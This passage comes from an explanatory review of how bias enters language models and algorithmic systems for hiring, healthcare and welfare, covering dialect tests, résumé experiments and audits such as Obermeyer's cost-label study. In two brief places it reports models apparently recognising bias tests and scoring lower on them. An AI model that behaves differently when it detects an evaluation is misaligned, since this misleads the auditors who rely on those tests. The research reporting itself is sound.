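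*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied Bai and colleagues' two tests to ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, using 24 sets of medical material. Every model showed bias. Average scores were highest for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in the medical tasks. Reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias scores.

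The two results are compatible, because half of Apsel and Jones's comparisons also showed no benefit, including the one for another Gemini model and the one in which they only added an instruction to think. Whether reasoning helps appears to depend on how a company trained its model, and perhaps on the subject. A reasoning mode that worked for one model on a list of names may therefore not protect patients when a hospital uses a different model.

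A model may also score lower only because it has recognised the exercise. Apsel and Jones concede that a reasoning model could do better on this task and still be biased in less obvious ways.

### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect tests indicate a person's group less explicitly than tests that use names. They draw on the matched guise technique, which linguists developed in the 1960s and in which listeners rate recordings of the same speaker using different accents or languages. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and measured how likely a model was to describe the writer of each text with particular adjectives.

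When asked directly about Black people, GPT-4 favoured adjectives such as "intelligent" and "passionate". When shown African American English with no mention of race, it favoured adjectives such as "rude" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's dialect was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

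These models are now old, but the finding about training still matters. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, training on human feedback did not reduce the dialect prejudice and could widen the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. A developer who tested only for overt stereotypes would have concluded that the training had worked.

German dialects produce a different pattern. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that models linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and that saying someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing dialect text did. This difference makes sense if post-training is what conceals prejudice against Black Americans, because companies have strong reasons to prevent a chatbot from insulting Black people but may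 never have thought about speakers of German dialects.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated pairs of tweets with the same meaning, either separately or side by side. Bias against African American English grew when the models rated the two versions together, just as GPT-4's bias grew when it had to choose between two people. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than a test of single applications would predict.

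When a test compares only two dialects, it is unclear what the model is reacting to. African American English signals race, but it also has low prestige in schools and offices. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University that added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to separate the effects of race and prestige. If models marked down Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige would be the likelier explanation, because both varieties point to Nigerian speakers. If they marked down both equally, the speakers' perceived origin would matter more.

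Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in different dialects, and had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They collected more than half a million scores for how strongly each model linked a writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady", and found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else", since the meaning is constant. Dialect is the immediate cause, but it may affect scores through more than its social associations. Training data probably contains far less Pidgin than Standard American English, and a model could rate a text lower merely because it is unfamiliar. That would be closer to technical bias than to a learned prejudice.

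Bias may also enter during post-training, when developers often use a reward model, a separate program trained on people's ratings to score answers and guide the chatbot's training. *Rejected Dialects* tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models often gave the African American Language version a lower score, and their accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for those texts. They also steered conversations towards White Mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. A chatbot could therefore acquire or strengthen a dialect bias at a stage that developers use to make it safer. But reward models usually start as pre-trained language models, so the preference for White Mainstream English may have come from those models.

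### Accents

Models that take speech as input can also respond to how a person sounds. *VIBE* (2026) played recordings of real speakers to several such models and compared the models' open-ended answers to speakers with different accents. Much of the testing used recordings of everyone reading the same paragraph. To check the results, the researchers repeated the accent tests on a second collection of recordings, which had 24 speakers, more varied sentences and a different set of first languages.

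The amount of bias depended heavily on the task. In the second collection, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a job candidate, on a scale where higher numbers mean that the answers differed more between accents. Advice also scored highest and candidate review lowest in the first collection. The models ranked similarly in both collections, with a correlation of 0.76.

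An audit of hiring alone would therefore have missed most of the problem. One possible reason the models showed less bias in hiring is that companies have trained them to be careful about job candidates, while a request for advice doesn't look like a situation where anyone could discriminate. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Recordings of real people make the test more realistic but less controlled. Two speakers with different accents also differ in pitch and speed and use different microphones, and with only 24 speakers, one unusual voice can affect a group's result. In the original matched guise technique, one person recorded every version, which kept the voice the same.

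### Invented job applicants

Hiring tests are the closest parallel to the original field experiments, and their results conflict. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used document embedding models to match more than 500 résumés with job descriptions. White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%, which is roughly the pattern we would expect if the models had copied human discrimination.

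In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had chatbots score about 361,000 randomly generated résumés for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower than comparable candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

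In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models favoured women over men and Black applicants over white ones, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

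| Study | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Matching résumés to job descriptions | White people and men |
| Bai and colleagues | Dividing two roles between two people | White people and men, for high-status roles |
| An and colleagues | Scoring one résumé | Women; Black men did worse |
| Rozado | Choosing between two résumés | Women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Deciding on interviews, with details of the company | Women and Black people |

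### Why the hiring results conflict

A popular explanation is that post-training overcorrects. A model learns from web text to favour white men, the company trains it not to, and the training goes too far. This explanation is consistent with the type of model Wilson and Caliskan tested, since embedding models aren't trained to answer people the way chatbots are. It is also consistent with the preference for gay candidates that Bai and colleagues found.

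A general overcorrection should also help Black men, but they did worse in An and colleagues' results. Companies may have worked harder on sexism than on racism, or prejudice against Black men in the training text may be stronger, so that the correction only partly offsets it. The final scores alone can't show which explanation is right. A stronger test would compare how one model scores the same applicants before and after post-training, which is possible when developers release both versions.

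Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict, even without differences in training. Bai and colleagues had models decide who should do which job, whereas Rozado had them choose the better candidate for a given job. A model can associate men with management and still choose a woman's résumé for a management post, just as a person can expect most nurses to be women and still be glad to hire a man. Small changes in the comparison can also matter, such as the applicants' ages in the résumés that ChatGPT graded for Guilbeault and colleagues.

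In Rozado's experiment, the models chose whichever candidate came first about 63% of the time, so the order of the résumés had a larger effect than the candidates' sex. This preference seems unlikely to reflect society's treatment of men and women. Rozado varied the order because a researcher who always listed the woman first would have mistaken much of this technical bias for a preference for women.

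Realistic context can reveal a bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against discrimination seemed to work in simple tests, but bias appeared when they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A model may associate a short, artificial request with a bias test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did explicitly in its reasoning in some of Lee and Lai's trials. A longer request gives the model more information to process and looks more like real work. This would explain why bias increases with context, but not why it favours Black applicants and women.

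Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies, and two models from the same company can give different results, so these figures do not describe the chatbots an employer would use today.

### Whether models simply reproduce society

The word-list and dialect tests support the view that models reproduce society's stereotypes. The links between women and the home, or between African American English and crime, are too familiar to be accidents of the algorithm, and training experiments have shown that models can learn such associations from text.

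The hiring tests are hard to reconcile with the view that models only copy employers' behaviour. Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment favoured applicants with white-sounding names, but some models favour those with Black-sounding names. Post-training can weaken a social pattern, reverse it, or keep it from appearing in answers to direct questions.

A reversed preference may still come from people. If the people who rate answers believe that employers should give women an advantage, and the model learns this from their ratings, the source is an attitude that existed before the system. It is also a bias if the advantage is unfair, but people disagree about that. If the raters wanted equal treatment and the training overcorrected, the source is technical. Either source could produce the same 57%, and people outside the company cannot tell which one did.

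Averages can also hide opposite biases. Suppose a model favours women by five points for nursing jobs and men by five points for engineering jobs, and the test includes equal numbers of both jobs. The overall gap would be zero, and an auditor who reported only that number would miss that the model had reproduced the traditional division of work.

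## Studies of systems in use

Tests with invented applicants show how a model responds to a name or a dialect, but an employer or hospital combines a model with its own rules, records and staff. Studies of systems in use examine what happened to real applicants and patients. Researchers rarely control much in these studies, so their ability to trace a disparity to its origin depends on which records the organisation kept and whether they could see them.

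### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program that was meant to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and make the choices more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial, describes how he studied the staff's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

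The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record.

In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their race or sex. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school also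 offered places to three people it had rejected.

The discrimination is well documented, with named complainants, an official inquiry and an admission by the school. Its origin is harder to establish. Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program only reproduced the panel's bias, citing the high correlation between its gradings and the panel's.

A high correlation between a program's scores and the panel's does not prove that the program added no bias of its own. A program that copied every grading and then took 8 points off each woman's score would add a large new bias. If men and women applied in equal numbers, and the panel's gradings had the same average for both and a standard deviation of 10 points, the program's scores would still correlate with the panel's at 0.93.

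The way Franglen built the program is better evidence. He based its rules on an analysis of what the staff did, and would have had little reason to include surnames and birthplaces if the panel had ignored them. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) also recalls Franglen saying at the time, "It used to be worse." Collier took this as confirmation of the bias. Franglen may have meant that the panel was more prejudiced than the program, but he could also have meant an earlier version of the program, and Collier published this account 34 years later.

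Before the inquiry, St George's looked fairer than many neighbouring schools. Students with non-European names made up 12% of its students and only 5% of those at Westminster Medical School. These figures mean little without the share of applicants who had such names at each school. If it had been 24% at St George's and 5% at Westminster, these applicants would have fared worse at St George's, relative to other applicants. Nobody could check the actual shares because the application form did not record race, and the Commission recommended adding a question about it.

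### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is much less well documented. The main account is a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to the sources, an Amazon team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people. It built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women alike for software jobs and other technical posts. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name.

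Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. One source said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Such verbs could act as proxies for sex even when the models ignored the more obvious words.

Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates" and declined to comment on the technical problems. The anonymous sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. There is no public count of applicants who lost an interview because of the tool, and there may have been no such applicants.

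Dastin attributes the preference for men to the training data, ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. But a male majority does not by itself teach a model to prefer men. If 850 men and 150 women applied and the company hired 10% of each, a model that learned to predict who was hired would give both sexes a 10% chance.

Something else must have produced the penalty. Recruiters may have preferred men, in which case the models learned from biased labels in the hiring records. Alternatively, the engineers may have chosen to train the models to find people whose résumés resembled those of past applicants or employees. The word "women's" would then count against a candidate because it was rare in a field with few women, even if every past decision had been fair. Dastin does not report which outcome the models predicted, so the published facts fit both explanations.

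The tool also had faults unrelated to sex. The sources said it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random. With so many models and terms, some words would have received misleading weights by chance. Chance seems unlikely to explain penalties on both "women's" and two women's colleges, but no one has published the size of those penalties or how many of the 500 models had them. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project, and by this account sexism was only one reason.

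### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Each place in a programme is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

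In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outsiders, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was built to predict and the patients' medical records. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured.

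The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

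An auditor who compared the scores with the algorithm's own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995.

This happened because equally ill patients did not receive equally expensive care. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Among people with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. If care for a white patient with four conditions costs $10,000 a year and care for a Black patient with the same four costs $8,200, an accurate prediction of cost gives the white patient a higher score, and the Black patient has to become sicker to reach it.

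Black patients also had a different mix of costs, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, even when they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less because of past abuses. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The study of the algorithm does not estimate how much of the $1,801 is due to each cause, but all of these causes predate the software.

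To estimate how many patients were affected, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients nearest the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure measures how far the scores were from equal treatment of equally ill people. It is not the share that a better algorithm would select, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't known in advance, and never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient.

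### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same patients, inputs and method, none used race, and only the label differed. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%, using data held back from training.

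| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Share who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also had more chronic illness, but accounted for less of the total spending. Whether that is a drawback depends on the programme's purpose. If the hospital mainly wants to save money, predicting cost has some merit, though Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies and can increase spending on primary care.

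Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' review of the algorithm's recommendations was therefore much less effective than a different label would have been.

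The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis, and the manufacturer repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

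This is unusually strong evidence about how a bias entered a system in use, because the medical records measured need separately from spending and the retraining experiment isolated the effect of the label. The relevant comparison in that experiment is between 14.1% and 26.7%, since the commercial product's 17.7% came from a model trained on other data.

Counting recorded conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The count may therefore also understate illness among Black patients. Laboratory results are less prone to this problem, though doctors have to order the tests. If either measure understates Black patients' illness, the study probably underestimated the bias.

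The pre-existing bias was unequal care, and it entered the algorithm through the choice of cost as the label. Dobbe and colleagues would class that choice as technical bias. Using cost was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

### Four million job applications

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm in depth. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of models from one company, pymetrics, but could not examine how the company had developed them. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information from the paper but not to veto it.

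Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, used as examples of good candidates, from random profiles in its own database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation, although some clients used finer categories. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend.

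The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people. The impact ratio is therefore 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. An earlier analysis by researchers at pymetrics also pooled all the applications and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under the US standard.

But applicants apply for particular jobs, and pooling can hide large gaps between groups within a job. Suppose one model recommends 60% of 1,000 white applicants and 42% of 400 Black applicants. Its impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the test. A second model recommends 50% of 1,000 white applicants and 60% of 600 Black applicants. Together they recommend 55% of white applicants and 52.8% of Black applicants, for a pooled ratio of 0.96, which passes.

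Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For Black applicants, they could test 772 of the positions, since the others had too few applicants who had stated their race. Of these, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. Without the correction, the number would have been 136. Adverse impact appeared in 5.3% of the testable positions for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

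Black people submitted 39,986 applications to the affected positions, or 25.9% of all their applications. This share is much higher than 10.6% because some positions attract far more applicants than others. The test was also more likely to flag positions with many applicants, because a gap is easier to detect statistically in a larger group. If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended.

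About 60% of applicants did not state their race, often because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Many positions therefore had too few applicants of known race to test, so the researchers expect they undercounted adverse impact. People who state their race may also differ from people who don't, which could raise or lower the estimates.

### Why the hiring disparity has no established source

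The study measures a disparity but does not establish its cause. An obvious possibility is that past discrimination shaped the workforces used as examples. The models could then have learned to rate highly whatever way of playing was common among the people those employers had already favoured.

Suppose half of the people profiled in the database play boldly and half cautiously, while 80% of a firm's chosen employees play boldly. A model trained on equal numbers of these employees and random profiles gives bold players a score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 and cautious players a score of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, and it recommends only bold players. If 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants play boldly, the impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, although the model has no information about race.

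Bold play might be common among the employees because prejudiced managers hired people like themselves, because it helps them do the job well, or because of which 50 people the employer picked for the exercise. The score and the ratio would be the same in each case. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance.

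The company's attempts to prevent bias make the results harder to explain. Its policy was to remove group differences from each model before using it, and outside researchers it funded found such a constraint in the seven models they inspected. A model might pass this check on one set of people and fail on later applicants if they play the games differently, which would be emergent bias. The study does not show whether this explains the results for any of the 82 positions.

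The models also turned some people down for every position they applied to, a harm that an audit of a single employer would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were not. On average, a model turned down 41.8% of applications. If every decision had been independent and every position equally selective, only about 3% of people would have failed all four times, and fewer than one in 5,000 would have failed all ten. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which allows for the selectiveness of each position.

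Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect every application in that time, and 42 models served more than one employer. By contrast, when the researchers reanalysed a field experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, they found that repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce. The two datasets cover different jobs and define success differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it shows how a bias that a prejudiced manager would apply at one firm could, in a shared system, affect the same applicant at several employers.

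These records cover game-based models from 2018 to 2022, not the language models that employers now use to read résumés. Another company bought pymetrics in August 2022.

### When a model chose better than the people it learned from

To find out whether applicants would have done better without a model, researchers have to compare it with the people it replaces. A disparity in the model's recommendations is not enough. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports such a comparison, from a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers.

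The company had trained a model on four years of applications for the job. Its inputs were the education, work history, skills and wording on each résumé. The label was whether the candidate had received an offer after the interviews. Everyone the screeners had rejected without an interview counted as a failure, so the label reflected the screeners' preferences as well as the candidates' ability.

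In the experiment, the model's choice about whom to interview overrode the human screeners' choice in randomly selected cases. Neither the candidates nor the screeners knew about the experiment. Cowgill could therefore observe what happened to candidates the model selected but the screeners would have rejected.

Candidates whom only the model chose were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those whom the screeners also chose. They were 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without work experience or an employee referral. The productivity gains came from these less traditional candidates.

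Cowgill's explanation is that the old screeners were inconsistent as well as biased. They sometimes interviewed candidates they would normally have passed over, perhaps because the screener was in a good mood or the file had reached a more sympathetic colleague. Each of these interviews was a small accidental experiment that gave the model data on how a neglected kind of candidate performed.

The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that a screener has to choose between a conventional candidate, who has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and an unconventional one, who has a 60% chance. Let q be the share of occasions on which the screener picks the unconventional candidate. A model trained on offers gives the two types these scores:

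unconventional = q × 0.6

conventional = (1 − q) × 0.3

If q is 40%, the unconventional candidate scores 0.24 and the conventional one 0.18. The model always picks the unconventional candidate, so it does better than the screener, who did so only 40% of the time. If q is 25%, the scores are 0.15 and 0.225. The model then always picks the conventional candidate and does worse than the screener, who chose correctly a quarter of the time. The model's choice switches at q = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third. This threshold is lower when the unconventional candidates are better.

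This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's proof that a model inherits prejudice when its developers count unseen outcomes as failures. Even in the favourable case, the model's score for the unconventional candidate is only a third higher than for the conventional one, when the true chance of passing is twice as high. The scores are still biased, but they rank the candidate more likely to pass first. Cowgill proves that bias in such scores disappears completely only if the humans chose at random, and no employer does that.

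The result also depends on the quality of the interviews. If interviewers underrate a group by a large enough margin, no amount of inconsistency among screeners can correct the model. In the experiment, the new hires' productivity on the job is some evidence that they did more than please the interviewers.

The company's situation was also favourable because it wanted to hire every qualified engineer it could find, so applicants were not competing for a fixed number of places. When an employer fills a few places from the top of a ranking, a small difference in scores can exclude a whole group, as the earlier hiring example showed. The study covered only one job at one firm, and a company whose screeners consistently reject a group would have no accidental experiments for its model to learn from.

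Cowgill also found that the model's weights were a poor guide to who gained from it. The weight on a characteristic and the effect of using the model on people with that characteristic often had opposite signs. A model can give inexperienced applicants a lower score and still help them, if human screeners penalised inexperience even more. Amazon's models may have marked down the word "women's", but that does not show whether women would have done worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters. Even if they would have done better, it would still have been unfair to penalise applicants for belonging to a women's chess club.

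An employer can deliberately interview candidates it knows little about, rather than rely on screeners' mistakes to learn about them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) presents an algorithm that gives these candidates extra credit because the firm can learn most from interviewing them. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers tried it on nearly 90,000 applications to one Fortune 500 company, collected over 40 months, and compared its choices with those of two conventional models and the firm itself. Li and colleagues argue that exploration can make hiring algorithms more efficient and more equitable. Unlike Cowgill, they worked with past applications, so they could not observe how candidates the firm had never interviewed would have performed.

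### How far each kind of study can trace a bias

A case history can reveal a step, such as Franglen's study of the panel, that can't be detected from the results. The method works best when investigators can read the rules and question the people who wrote them. Case histories are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because cases become known when somebody complains or talks to a reporter. Burke and Collier were already studying discrimination in medical schools when they learned of the program at their own. A school without such staff might have run a similar program for years without anyone outside knowing.

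Outcome data can show how common a disparity is, provided that the records identify the groups and the researcher analyses each job separately. They are least useful for finding its cause. In the earlier example, a company hired 400 people from group A and 300 from group B, and prejudice, poor schools or a rival firm could each have produced the gap. Four million such records would make the ratio more precise but would not show which of these caused the gap.

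A field experiment can show whether a model makes things better or worse than the existing process. Suppose applicants are assigned at random to managers or a model, and the impact ratio is 0.75 under the managers and 0.90 under the model. The switch to the model caused the improvement, but the remaining gap may still come from the managers' old decisions, unequal schooling or the model's design. If the model had produced a ratio of 0.60 instead, the switch would have done harm, but the experiment would not show whether the model had copied the managers' prejudice and applied it more consistently than they did, or had added a flaw of its own.

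Obermeyer and colleagues got further in tracing the bias to its origin because they had the label and an independent measure of the quality it stood for, and could retrain a model with a different label. Anyone with pymetrics' training records could do a similar study. A researcher could take the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants and retrain each model on a different set of employees, such as those with the best sales figures instead of those whom managers had nominated. The researcher could also test the other half of the training data by replacing only the random comparison profiles. If the disparity shrank when the employees changed and stayed the same when the profiles did, it probably entered through the choice of employees. Showing that the employer's past treatment of Black workers was responsible would still require records of who had applied for those jobs and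 how well they could have done them.

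## Attempts to remove pre-existing bias

An attempt to remove a bias can also show where in the system it lies. If engineers change one part and a disparity shrinks, that part was at least carrying the bias. The hospital algorithm selected far more Black patients when it predicted illness instead of cost, so much of its bias came in through the label. Pymetrics had a policy of removing group differences from its hiring models, but some positions still showed adverse impact on Black applicants, so a check before release was not enough.

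The most direct remedy is to change the training data, as in the pronoun experiment. But most organisations start with a finished model or with records they cannot replace, so they have to intervene elsewhere.

### Predicting pain instead of a doctor's grade

Doctors usually judge the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale called the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses. The cause matters for treatment because surgery can help only if the problem is in the knee.

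*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study by Emma Pierson and colleagues that tried to separate these explanations. The grade was developed decades ago among white British people, so it may overlook causes of pain that are more common in other groups. Pierson and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the grade a radiologist would give. They trained it on X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

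On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than that of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's score instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. This suggests that much of the "unexplained" pain had a physical cause that the standard grade did not record.

Training the network to predict pain was an improvement even without Black patients in the data, and a much larger one with them. When the researchers left Black patients out, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did. Networks trained on racially mixed samples of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

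The researchers also simulated a rule that used the network's score to decide who might qualify for a knee replacement. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that these extra operations would relieve pain, since the study did not follow any treatment decisions.

Grote and Keeling point out that Pierson and colleagues gave no causal explanation for their result, and it is hard to tell which features of an X-ray a neural network uses. In research described by Dartmouth Health, researchers used the same collection of knee X-rays to train models that "predicted" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees do not show this, so the models must have relied on incidental patterns in the images. The pain network might likewise have picked up signs of a patient's race, which would make it appear to explain a racial gap without finding the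 cause. Pierson and colleagues tested this and found that their network predicted pain better than the standard grade even within racial groups. The network therefore did not rely on race alone, but it may have relied on it in part, in which case the 43% figure is too high.

The new measure could also be less accurate for white patients. Grote and Keeling call this worry speculative, but argue that such an algorithm could still be acceptable if doctors took its weakness into account and their final diagnoses were fair. This would be difficult for doctors, who corrected only a little of the algorithm's bias in the hospital programme that used predicted costs.

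Changing the label works only if someone has recorded a better one. According to slides published by the National Academies, every hospital's archive has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find. Pierson and colleagues could use such a collection because a publicly funded study had already asked thousands of people about their knees. There also has to be a reason to trust the new label more than the old one. Patients' reports of pain are a good label because the patient's experience is what the doctor wants to treat. An employer has no equivalent record for the applicants it turned down, because they never did the job.

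### Reweighting the data in Amsterdam

Amsterdam used past investigations to train a model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city had no better label than an official's judgement that an application was "investigation-worthy", which it admitted was open to interpretation. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists obtained the code and designed tests, which the city ran on its own data because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

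The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Wrongly flagging someone therefore harmed them even if their application eventually succeeded.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

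The evidence does not fit well with the obvious explanation that the model had copied the officials' prejudice. In the old manual process, officials wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones. The model learned from those officials' cases, yet it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. One possible reason is that its training data were unlike ordinary applications. More than half of the cases in the data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas the manual process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

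Whether the model was biased, and against whom, also depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
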